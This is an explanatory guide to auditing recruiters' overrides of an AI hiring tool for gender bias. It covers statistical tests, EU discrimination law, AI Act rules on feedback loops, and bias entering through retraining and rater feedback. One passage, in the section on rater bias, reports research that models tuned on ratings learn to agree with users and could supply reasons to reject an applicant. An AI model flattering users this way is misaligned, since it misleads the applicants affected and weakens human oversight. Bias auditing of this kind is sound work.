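Suppose career breaks don't affect how well people do the job. The tool in the worked example could have arrived at 400 men and 320 women by recommending 60% of applicants without a break and only 20% of those with one.

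| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Career break | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| All applicants | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

Women lost 80 interviews because of the penalty for career breaks, but an auditor who adjusts for career breaks finds identical rates in both rows and reports no bias. Jung and colleagues illustrate the point with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement had little to do with job performance and excluded many Black employees. A regression that controlled for having a diploma would have hidden that harm.

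Two variables are particularly risky to control for in an audit of reviewers. One is a rating that the recruiter entered, such as "team fit", because a prejudiced recruiter can give a biased rating and then make decisions consistent with that rating. The other is the tool's own score. If the tool underrates women, a woman with a score of 38 is better qualified than a man with the same score, and recruiters who treat the two alike leave the tool's bias in place. Algorithm Audit adds a similar caveat to its comparisons within risk categories, because the risk ratings were biased.

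A safer approach is to adjust only for qualifications that the job requires and that neither the tool nor the reviewer assessed, such as a licence or a language certificate. The auditor should choose these qualifications before seeing any results and report the gap with and without the adjustment. If the gap shrinks sharply after one adjustment, someone should check whether the job needs that qualification.

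#### Risk-adjusted regression

Where the employer has a good measure of success, Jung and colleagues propose another method. The auditor first uses all available information, including group membership, to estimate each person's chance of success. The auditor then compares decisions about people with the same estimated chance. Applied to favourable overrides, the model would be:

log-odds of an override = θ + g(estimated chance of success)

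The function g describes how overrides depend on suitability. A career break now counts only as far as it predicts success. The term θ is 0 for men and measures the remaining difference for women. Without any adjustment, θ for favourable overrides in the worked example is about −0.75, so women's odds of a favourable override are roughly half of men's. Finally, the auditor calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gap.

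Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and found that police searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to carry one. The disparity was substantially larger than the estimate from a standard regression. The method suits police searches because a search either finds a weapon or does not. Hiring rarely has such a clear outcome, and a model that predicts managers' appraisals will be biased if the appraisals are.

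### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases

A gap in the team's results may come from a few recruiters or from all of them. Comparing their individual figures is misleading if one handles engineering vacancies and another handles care work. The software can solve this by assigning files for the same vacancies at random. Each recruiter then gets a similar mix over time, so differences too large to be chance must come from the recruiters. This is easy when recruiters share a queue, but impractical when each one specialises in a trade. The auditor then has to compare recruiters within each trade, which gives weaker evidence.

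Audit results can change how an employer handles overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to highly salient events. A ban on overrides would have improved average performance but lost the gains from the best judges' overrides. At Jobindex, by contrast, individual recruiters accounted for very little of the variation in the gender ratio, so it would be more useful to audit the search software and instructions they share.

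Randomising access to the tool tests whether it changes how people treat each group. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a US child protection agency, where teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. They could consult a risk score for a random selection of the 4,681 cases. Without the score, they investigated Black children much more often than others. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. Only 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so Grimon and Mills advise caution about this result.

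A tool can also widen a gap between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed a randomised trial of a risk assessment for people under arrest. The assessment appeared to increase an existing gender difference in the decisions and had little effect on racial differences. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge.

### Small samples and many comparisons

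Few employers have 2,000 applicants for similar jobs. With 100 men, 100 women and the same override rates, the values of z in the worked example would fall from 3.4 and 2.6 to about 1.1 and 0.8, and neither gap could be distinguished from chance. An inconclusive result in a small sample is not evidence of fairness. The auditor can pool several months of decisions, use an exact test such as Fisher's for small counts, and report a margin of error in every case. Even with 2,000 applicants, the final ratio of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.82.

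Individual reviewers make far fewer decisions. If 20 recruiters shared the 1,280 recommended rejections equally, each would review only 30 men and 34 women. As with seeded error tests, checking that many recruiters one by one is likely to produce false alarms. A common remedy is a multilevel model, which pulls each recruiter's estimate towards the team average, more strongly for those with fewer decisions.

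The same problem arises when an auditor checks many characteristics. Five characteristics and two directions of override make ten tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each result must have a p-value below 0.5%. The gap in favourable overrides passes at 0.06%, but the gap in adverse overrides fails at 1%. The gap in adverse overrides may still be real, so it is sensible to test it again on the next batch of decisions.

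All these tests treat decisions as independent. If a single recruiter made 30 of the 60 favourable overrides for men, the figures reflect that person's behaviour more than the team's, and the auditor should repeat the analysis without that recruiter's decisions.

#### Searching for affected groups without group data

An employer that cannot obtain data on ethnicity can still look for unusual patterns. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool for this and tests it on the student-grant data. The tool repeatedly divides people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for those with unusually high rates of some result, such as a high-risk rating. Because a search like this will nearly always find something, the tool forms the clusters on one part of the data, tests them on another, and applies the Bonferroni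 correction.

In the published version of Algorithm Audit's analysis, the software had no data on students' origins. It found one cluster with a high-risk rate of 53% and another with a rate of 3%. The first contained only vocational students, many of whom lived close to their parents, and both characteristics are more common among students with a non-European background. An employer could run the same search on adverse overrides. The search might show that recruiters often turn down people with career breaks and part-time jobs, but a person would still have to work out whom this affects and whether it is justified.

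### Reading the recorded reasons

Once the figures show a gap, the written reasons can help to locate it. Suppose that 25 of the 60 favourable overrides for men cite "relevant experience the tool did not count", but only five of the 34 for women do. The auditor should then check whether women whose rejections recruiters left in place had similar experience. If they did, recruiters applied a legitimate ground unequally; if not, the gap may reflect a real difference between the applicants. The auditor therefore has to read files where the recruiter agreed with the tool as well as overrides. Whoever reads the files should not know the applicant's group while judging whether a reason is sound.

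The reasons for decisions can also suggest that bias comes from the reviewers' instructions rather than the reviewers themselves. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials at the Dutch agency were prejudiced. It mentions the work instructions as a possible cause, such as a rule that excluded student houses from home visits. Staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people lived at the address. Officials could have produced the same disparity by following such rules faithfully. The audit did not establish how the disparity arose, so the instructions remain only a plausible explanation.

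### Paired cases

The most direct test of unequal treatment uses paired files, like those suggested for seeded error tests. The two versions in each pair differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The software should assign the versions to recruiters at random, and no recruiter should see both versions from a pair.

Suppose an auditor prepares 300 files in two versions, with these results:

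| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 90 | 60 |
| Man's version rejected | 30 | 120 |

The 210 pairs with matching decisions show no difference in treatment. In the other 90, the decisions favoured the man 60 times and the woman 30 times. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, gives z = (60 − 30) ÷ √90 = 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Recruiters often disagree for reasons unrelated to gender, but random disagreement should favour each version about equally.

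The auditor can also vary the recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), based on a field experiment in selective college admissions, asks whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person. That shows how much the score influences reviewers without anyone having to know who was right. Combining this idea with paired files gives four versions of each file. The invitation rates might look like this:

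| | Tool recommends interview | Tool recommends rejection | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Woman's version | 76% | 36% | 40 points |

In this invented result, recruiters treat men and women almost alike when the tool's advice is positive, but they accept negative advice much more readily when it is about a woman. A general course on automation bias would miss this difference.

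Paired cases share the usual problem that people take more care in a test, and they can also miss bias because both versions contain the same career history. A recruiter who rejects everyone with a career break will reject both versions, so the test shows equal treatment even if the practice excludes far more women than men. To examine this practice, the auditor has to vary the career break itself and then check how many men and women have one.

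### When nobody knows the correct decision

The figures in the worked example show that recruiters treated equally qualified groups differently, but not which of the 146 overrides were mistakes. To find the mistakes, the auditor needs to know who should have been interviewed, and each source of evidence for that has gaps.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
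| Later outcomes | Whether the people who advanced did well | Whether the rejected people would have done well |
| Expert panel | Whether informed people, judging blind, would have decided otherwise | Whether the panel is right, or free of the same prejudice |
| Paired cases | Whether the attribute changed the decision | Which of the two decisions was right |

#### Later outcomes

Outcomes are missing for rejected applicants because rejection prevents them from occurring. In the worked example, the employer can eventually learn how some of the 440 men and 322 women performed, but not how the 560 rejected men and 678 rejected women would have performed. Performance data therefore cannot show that a recruiter wrongly rejected good women.

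Auditors can compare success rates among the people who advanced. If the women do better than the men, recruiters may have demanded more of them. Economists call this an outcome test, and Jung and colleagues use a lending example to show how it can mislead. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same rule to both groups, but its Black borrowers repay more often, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against them.

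In the Dutch case, the selection rates and an outcome test suggest opposite conclusions. By the published counts for 2014, home visits found misuse for about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the other visited students. An outcome test would therefore suggest that staff had checked the non-European group too little. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of misuse findings in this group mostly to excessive checking. More checking can explain why visits found more cases, but not why a larger share of the visits found misuse. Staff may have had good grounds for selecting these students, misuse may have been more common among them, or the visits may have been biased. The audit could not examine the visits for bias, and the agency's random sample was too small to compare how common misuse was in the two groups.

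An employer could learn more by interviewing a larger random sample of applicants whom both the tool and the recruiter rejected, without telling the interviewers about the rejections. But if 20% of the rejected men and 30% of the rejected women were suitable, the employer would need to interview about 290 men and 290 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When files are assigned at random, an auditor can look for signs of bias more easily by comparing reviewers. Suppose one recruiter invites 50 of 100 applicants, of whom 30 turn out to be suitable, and a stricter colleague with a similar pile invites 40, of whom 26 are suitable. The ten extra invitations produced four more suitable people. If the first recruiter would have invited everyone the second did, about 40% of the applicants whom only the stricter recruiter would have rejected were suitable. An auditor can calculate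 this figure separately for men and women, but needs many more files than this for a reliable answer.

Grimon and Mills avoided much of the problem by using hospital records, which exist for children whether or not social workers investigated their families. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower among children in cases where social workers had access to the risk score. Employers rarely have comparable data because they don't know how rejected applicants perform elsewhere.

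#### Expert panels

A panel can judge both rejected and accepted applicants. Its members should assess files independently, without seeing the tool's recommendation, the recruiter's decision or the applicant's group. The sample should include recommendations that recruiters followed as well as those they overrode. If the panel would have interviewed most of the 32 women whom recruiters turned down but few of the 20 men, the adverse overrides look much worse than they do from the rates alone.

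The less the panel's members agree, the less reliable their verdicts are. The technical recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment reached only about 0.24 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel that agrees so little cannot serve as a standard for individual decisions, and even close agreement may reflect an assumption that everyone in the trade shares. Laux and Ruschemeier add that providers, deployers, legislators and judges may each define a fair outcome differently. The auditor should therefore ask the panel whether an applicant meets the stated job requirements, which is easier to agree on than who deserves an interview.

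### What the figures mean in EU discrimination law

The AI Act gives no guidance on how large a gap is too large. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act mentions discriminatory impacts and unfair biases without specifying any fairness measure. The standard comes from discrimination law, which distinguishes two forms of discrimination.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a comparable person because of a protected characteristic. A recruiter discriminates directly by reversing a man's rejection but upholding an equally qualified woman's because she is a woman. The employer cannot justify this with a business aim. The law allows only narrow exceptions, though those for age are wider. Paired cases provide the most relevant evidence, because they isolate the effect of the characteristic. The unequal override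 rates in the worked example support a finding of direct discrimination only to the extent that the groups were comparable.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A practice of never reversing rejections of people with career breaks could be indirect discrimination. Holstege and colleagues classify the Dutch home checks as indirect discrimination. According to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024), the education minister accepted that the checks discriminated even though nobody had used students' background as a criterion. The government apologised and set aside €61 million in compensation.

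The line between direct and indirect discrimination is not always clear. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) discusses *Jyske Finans*, in which a lender required extra identity checks for an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court of Justice did not consider this direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. An auditor who finds that recruiters treat applicants born abroad differently should therefore not assume that a court would equate country of birth with ethnicity.

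In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) make a related distinction between individual fairness, where people with the same attributes get similar results, and group fairness, where groups get proportionally similar results. A team that consistently applies an unjustified rule can pass a paired-case test of individual fairness and still produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.73. An employer needs both kinds of test to look for both forms of discrimination.

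#### The 80% rule

Auditors often treat a ratio of 0.80 as the limit of acceptable inequality. The figure comes from US guidelines on employee selection. Kaya and Bogers use it only for illustration and warn that it may not apply in the EU. In the worked example, the tool's ratio is exactly 0.80, and the recruiters' decisions lower it. Neither result determines whether the treatment is lawful under EU law. A ratio of 0.85 could still reflect unlawful treatment of individual women, and one of 0.73 could be lawful if a necessary job requirement explained it.

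*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) finds that neither EU legislation nor the Court of Justice has set a clear threshold for a "particular disadvantage". The Court assesses disadvantage in context. For example, it found that a minimum height requirement of 1.70 metres was prima facie indirect discrimination because it disadvantaged far more women than men.

The Court gave its fullest guidance on statistics in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted over a long period. National courts must also consider whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect chance or short-term effects.

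Statistical tests are relevant to those last two points, but a z of 3.4 does not prove discrimination, and a z of 1.1 does not rule it out. Significance depends heavily on the number of decisions, so a trivial gap can be statistically significant at a very large employer. An auditor's report should therefore give the size of the gap, its margin of error, how long it has lasted, and any job requirement that might explain it. Such a report may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, and a gap that recurs every quarter will be harder to dismiss than a single striking result.

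## Keeping biased decisions from retraining the system

In the worked example, recruiters' overrides lowered the ratio of women's to men's interview rates from 0.80 to 0.73. If the provider retrains the tool on those decisions, the next version will recommend more candidates like those the recruiters chose, and the wider gap can persist even after those recruiters leave.

### How human feedback reaches the system

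Biased decisions reach the model most directly when reviewers' final decisions are used as labels, the answers that a model learns to predict. If a recruiter changes a hiring tool's "reject" to "interview", the file enters the training data as an example of someone to interview. Confirmed recommendations enter it too, so when a recruiter confirms a rejection without reading the file, the label repeats the tool's output.

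Some providers collect only corrections. In its guide to robustness, AESIA (2025) describes a system that flags possibly false police reports. When the system makes a mistake, staff can enter the right answer, and the system prepares an anonymised copy for use in later updates. Collecting only corrections saves effort but produces a skewed sample. In the worked example, 60 of the 80 overrides for men were favourable, against 34 of the 66 for women. If a model were trained only on these files, "interview" would be recorded as the right answer for 75% of the men and 52% of the women in its training data.

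Tools built on language models can also learn from ratings, such as a recruiter's choice of the better of two CV summaries. The provider uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. It then tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

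A successful complaint also produces a corrected decision that the provider can add to the training data. But complaints probably come from people who know their rights and write the language well, so the corrections will mostly concern applicants like them.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers, to check compliance. But if employers report that the tool misreads Polish forklift licences, the provider will also want to correct this in the next version. AESIA advises providers to record human feedback so that they can use it in the next version.

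Providers may also train a tool on decisions pooled from many customers. One employer's habits can then affect applicants at other companies, even companies whose own reviewers treat everyone alike. Before buying a tool, an employer should ask whether the provider trains it on customers' decisions and, if so, which customers' decisions it uses.

### What Article 15(4) requires

The last part of Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must design these systems to eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article does not specify a method or a maximum amount of remaining bias.

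This wording fits confirmed recommendations better than overrides, because a provider could argue that an override is a person's decision, not a biased output of the system. However, Article 15(4) begins with a broader duty to make systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those due to "their interaction with natural persons". A provider that trains on recruiters' decisions would struggle to explain why biased overrides fall outside both rules.

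#### Whether periodic retraining counts

It is unclear whether a tool that its provider retrains once a year "continues to learn". A narrow reading limits the phrase to systems that learn automatically during use. Recital 12 supports this reading by describing adaptiveness after deployment as a self-learning capability that lets a system change while in use.

In its advice, AESIA takes the wider view and extends its recommended measures for continuous learning to systems that providers retrain through updates. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, also illustrates Article 15(4) with a hiring system retrained on its own biased output. Neither source is binding, but the wider view fits the rule's purpose, because a yearly update can pass on the same bias as a daily one.

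The data rules make this dispute less important. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. Point (g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. These duties apply however often the provider retrains, so a provider that successfully argued that Article 15(4) did not cover its yearly update would still have to check the recruiters' decisions for bias before training on them.

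Retraining may also be a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and documented them. Article 15(4), the rule on feedback loops, uses the same phrase, "continue to learn", so a provider that relies on the exemption for its yearly retraining cannot easily deny that Article 15(4) applies.

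CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper written with support or input from companies including Microsoft, treats routine retraining as a grey area. In its example, an HR department regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, and the model's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Training on new human feedback and changing human oversight may also affect compliance, according to the paper. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was preparing them.

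Until then, a provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing its planned retraining in the initial assessment and setting limits for each group. It might specify that no update may lower the selection-rate ratio on a fixed set of test files by more than a stated amount. An update that exceeds the limit would need a new assessment of whether it is a substantial modification.

### How a gap grows with each retraining

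Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply every year. Each new model recommends the same share of each group as the recruiters interviewed the year before. Every year, the recruiters reverse 10% of the model's rejections of men and 5% of its rejections of women, and they turn down 5% of the men it recommends and 10% of the women.

| Version of the tool | Men recommended | Women recommended | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Ratio after review |
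|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 320 | 440 | 322 | 0.73 |
| After one retraining | 440 | 322 | 474 | 324 | 0.68 |
| After two retrainings | 474 | 324 | 503 | 325 | 0.65 |
| After many retrainings | 667 | 333 | 667 | 333 | 0.50 |

To see where the ratio of 0.50 comes from, let p be the share of a group that the tool recommends, r the share of its rejections that recruiters reverse, and v the share of its approvals that they turn down. The share that gets an interview, which the next model will recommend, is:

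next p = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)r

The first term is the recommended applicants whom recruiters keep, and the second is the rejected applicants whom they rescue. The share stops changing when recruiters turn down as many people as they rescue, so that pv = (1 − p)r. Solving for p gives:

p = r ÷ (r + v)

This limit is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or two thirds, for men and 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third, for women. Each retraining closes 15% of the remaining distance to these limits, because r + v is 0.15 for both groups. After ten retrainings, the ratio would be 0.53.

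An employer that counted only women's interviews would miss the problem, because that count rises slightly every year. The ratio falls because men's interviews rise much faster.

The original tool's bias does not affect the limit of the ratio. If the first version had recommended 400 men and 400 women, the ratio after review would have been 0.89 in the first year, 0.80 in the second and 0.74 in the third, and would still have approached 0.50. But if recruiters had used the original, biased tool and applied the men's override rates to women too, the ratio would have risen to 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, and eventually to 1. Retraining on human decisions can therefore correct a biased tool if the reviewers treat both groups equally.

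The model is too simple to forecast what a real tool would do. In it, total interviews grow from 762 to 1,000, although most employers have a limited number of places. It also assumes that recruiters keep overriding the tool at the same rate even as its recommendations come to match their preferences. If they stopped overriding after the first retraining, the ratio would remain at 0.73. Real models learn from the details in each file, and may reproduce only part of the recruiters' bias or exaggerate it. Providers also often keep older decisions in the training data, which slows the change.

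### What rejected applicants cannot show

The model above learns to predict recruiters' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. A provider might prefer to train the tool on how well people did the job, but it can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. This gap makes past decisions hard to audit, and it can perpetuate itself in training. If recruiters never interview welders with a five-year career break, the data will contain no examples of such welders succeeding. A model trained on that data has no evidence for recommending them, and because it rejects them, the next model has none either.

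*Hiring as Exploration*, by Li and colleagues, simulated screening algorithms at a large American company. It describes two common ways to handle missing outcomes for applicants who were never interviewed. Some vendors train a model to predict the recruiter's decision to interview, which lets them use data on every applicant. Others predict who was eventually hired and count everyone without an interview as a failure. Both methods treat the recruiter's decision as proof of the applicant's quality. A 2019 paper by Rambachan and Roth, which the study cites, found that these methods tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

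Li and colleagues instead trained their models only on people who had been interviewed, to predict whether the company would hire them. This still left the hiring managers' judgement in the data. Job performance would have been a better measure, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating.

#### Selecting some people in order to learn

The study tests a way to fill the gap, which is to interview some applicants because the model is uncertain about them. It compares a conventional model, which picks the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired, with one that uses this score:

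score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose backgrounds differ from those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 15% and 0.06. With a bonus of twice the uncertainty, the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.27, so the second gets the interview. The company then learns more about people with that background, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

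Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated interview decisions on 39,947 later applications. They updated both models with new results after every 100 applicants.

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
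| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. The researchers inferred how those applicants would have done from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not show, but the researchers found no sign of this. The company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

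The simulation could also learn only from people the company had interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it learned from those five. A live trial might therefore give different results.

The ethical objection is that the employer uses applicants to improve its tool. When the company interviews someone in order to learn, it may pass over an applicant with a higher predicted chance, who gains nothing from what the company discovers. The bonus can also depend on ethnicity. Asian applicants received smaller bonuses because they were common in this company's data, and their share of those selected fell from 57% under recruiters to 43%. In the EU, lowering someone's score because of their ethnic origin would probably be direct discrimination.

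Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the model reduces the second problem. The Asian share then rose to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. The first problem remains, but conventional screening also disadvantages the people who never get a chance under it. An employer could make exploration fairer by reserving a small share of interviews for it, choosing by lottery among applicants who meet the stated requirements, and telling applicants in advance.

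### How people and AI amplify each other's bias

The retraining calculation assumes that recruiters' preferences stay the same. But *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people can become more biased by working with a biased system.

In their first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

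Another 50 people then did the task with this model. They answered first, saw the model's answer, and could then change their own. They had chosen "more sad" 50% of the time when working alone. With the model, they chose it in an average of 56% of their first answers, rising from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. The rate did not increase significantly when people saw other people's answers instead.

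Noise in the labels largely explains why the model exaggerated the original bias. When the researchers trained it on almost entirely correct labels with a three-point lean towards "more sad", its bias stayed at three points, but when they used random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in the input predicts the label, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer.

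This matters for hiring because recruiters' decisions are noisy. Suppose recruiters interview 53% of borderline men and 47% of borderline women, and nothing else in the files predicts their choice. A model that can infer gender and must answer yes or no would match the recruiters' decisions most often by recommending all of the men and none of the women. Tools that rank applicants can produce a similar result once someone applies a cut-off.

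In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their own average overestimate from 0.6 points to 2.7. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had the same measured influence.

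A further test used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When asked for a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. After viewing such images, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The figure did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

These results do not show how far a recruiter's judgement would drift over months. The tasks were short and mostly unlike reading a CV, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. They also did not train another model on the final group's answers, so they observed only part of the loop. Still, the first experiment reveals a weakness in asking reviewers to judge each file before they see the recommendation. Doing so prevents the tool from influencing that judgement, but the reviewer may already have absorbed its bias from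 recommendations on earlier files.

### Bias among the people who rate language models

The people whose ratings tune language models can introduce bias in similar ways. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that their judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the rating screen. Raters also tend to prefer longer and more confident answers. A recruitment tool tuned on such ratings might learn to write confident summaries that discourage the recruiter from checking the CV.

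*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews evidence that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect their labels. Sap and colleagues found this for judgements of toxic language. Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. This could weaken oversight in hiring. If a recruiter asks whether a woman with two children will really want to travel, a model that has learned to agree with users may supply reasons to reject her.

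The paper's own hypothesis is that stress also changes what raters prefer. RLHF commonly assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the answers' scores:

chance of preferring A = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability, with equal scores giving 50%. If the scores depend on the rater's state, the reward model learns an average over the raters' states. Random differences between raters tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a shift that affects most raters in the same direction does not, even if they work separately.

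Checking whether raters agree may therefore miss the problem, because people working under the same conditions can make the same mistake. Correlated errors also make the average of a group's ratings less precise. If the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, averaging ten raters is about as precise as averaging 3.6 independent ones, since 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test their hypothesis but report no measurements of their own, so the effect of stress remains speculative. The evidence on raters' backgrounds and preferences is stronger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect labels that change over time. A provider could give the same raters a few fixed comparisons every month, including pairs of CV summaries that differ only in the applicant's gender. A provider that builds on another company's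 language model usually cannot inspect the original ratings, so it has to test the finished tool.

### Controls before each retraining

Never retraining would avoid these loops, but a tool can become less accurate as jobs and applicants change. AESIA accepts that retraining is often necessary and wants providers and deployers to ensure that the system stays as accurate and robust as it was before. Its guide covers tracing data, testing updates and restoring earlier versions. Six controls are useful for a hiring tool, in the following order.

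#### Record where each label came from

AESIA recommends tools that trace the origin of data and track changes to datasets. Each label should also show who made the decision and whether that person had already seen the system's recommendation.

| Origin of the label | Main risk | Suggested use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the recommendation | The tool learns from its own output | Exclude |
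| Reviewer confirmed it after seeing it | The reviewer may have deferred to the tool | Use only after checking a sample |
| Reviewer overrode it | Selective override | Check by group and reviewer |
| Reviewer judged the file first | The reviewer's own bias | Prefer to confirmations, but check by group |
| Successful complaint | Complainants are unlike other applicants | Use the correction, and look for similar files |
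| Test file with a planted error | False data | Exclude |

If the provider excluded every confirmed recommendation, the remaining training data would be mostly overrides, with the skew described earlier. The provider should therefore choose training files at random and improve their labels, instead of keeping only files with corrections.

#### Have a sample judged independently

A blind expert panel like the one suggested for auditing reviewers can also label a random sample of files. Its members should not regularly use the tool, because Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that regular users may have absorbed its bias.

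Having an independent panel judge a moderate sample of files can greatly reduce the bias in the tool's recommendations. Suppose the panel judges 400 of the 2,000 files in the worked example each year and would interview 40% of each group. The provider retrains the tool on the panel's decisions for those files and the recruiters' decisions for the rest. Under the same assumptions as before, the ratio in the tool's recommendations would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.50, and the ratio after review would settle at 0.70. At five minutes per file, the sample would take one judge about 33 hours. The benefit depends on the panel being fair, so the provider should also check the panel's decisions by group.

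#### Check labels by group and reviewer

The provider and employer can apply the tests for auditing overrides to the training data before it is used. If one recruiter made most of the favourable overrides for men, the independent panel should judge those files again, along with comparable women's files. Deleting the recruiter's overrides would restore the tool's recommendations, which may be biased too.

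artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* links providers' use of special category data to the bias checks in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), so the legal basis is clearer here than for a general audit of recruiters. But if the employer holds the group data, it has to run the check itself, because Article 4a bars it from passing on special category data. It can send the provider totals and a list of files that need a new judgement, chosen so that the list does not reveal anyone's group.

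#### Hold back an untouched test set

The provider needs to set aside files that it never uses for training and have independent judges label them. If the usual reviewers labelled them, a model would score well by copying the reviewers' bias. In Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, the biased model matched the participants' answers 69% of the time but the correct answers only 66% of the time.

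The test set needs enough files from each group to reveal a meaningful gap. The provider should also keep it away from developers, who might otherwise adjust the model until it does well on those particular files. As jobs change, the provider can add a new set and keep the old one for comparison.

#### Compare the old and new models by group

Both models should process the same test files before the new one goes into use. Suppose the new model changes 60 rejections to interviews and 20 interviews to rejections among 1,000 men. Among 1,000 women, it changes 34 rejections to interviews and 32 interviews to rejections. The new model then recommends a net 40 more men for interview, but only two more women.

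The auditor should compare how each person's result changed between the two models. The difference in these changes between men and women has a z of 3.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the auditor treated the two models' results as coming from different people, z would be only about 1.3, and the auditor might wrongly dismiss the difference.

In one of AESIA's examples, software tests each update and checks its accuracy before distributing it. For a hiring tool, the provider should also set limits for each group before seeing the results, and each update should have to meet them. The guide also recommends a canary deployment, in which only a small share of users get the new version at first. An employer could try the new version on a few vacancies and compare recommendations and overrides with those for similar vacancies.

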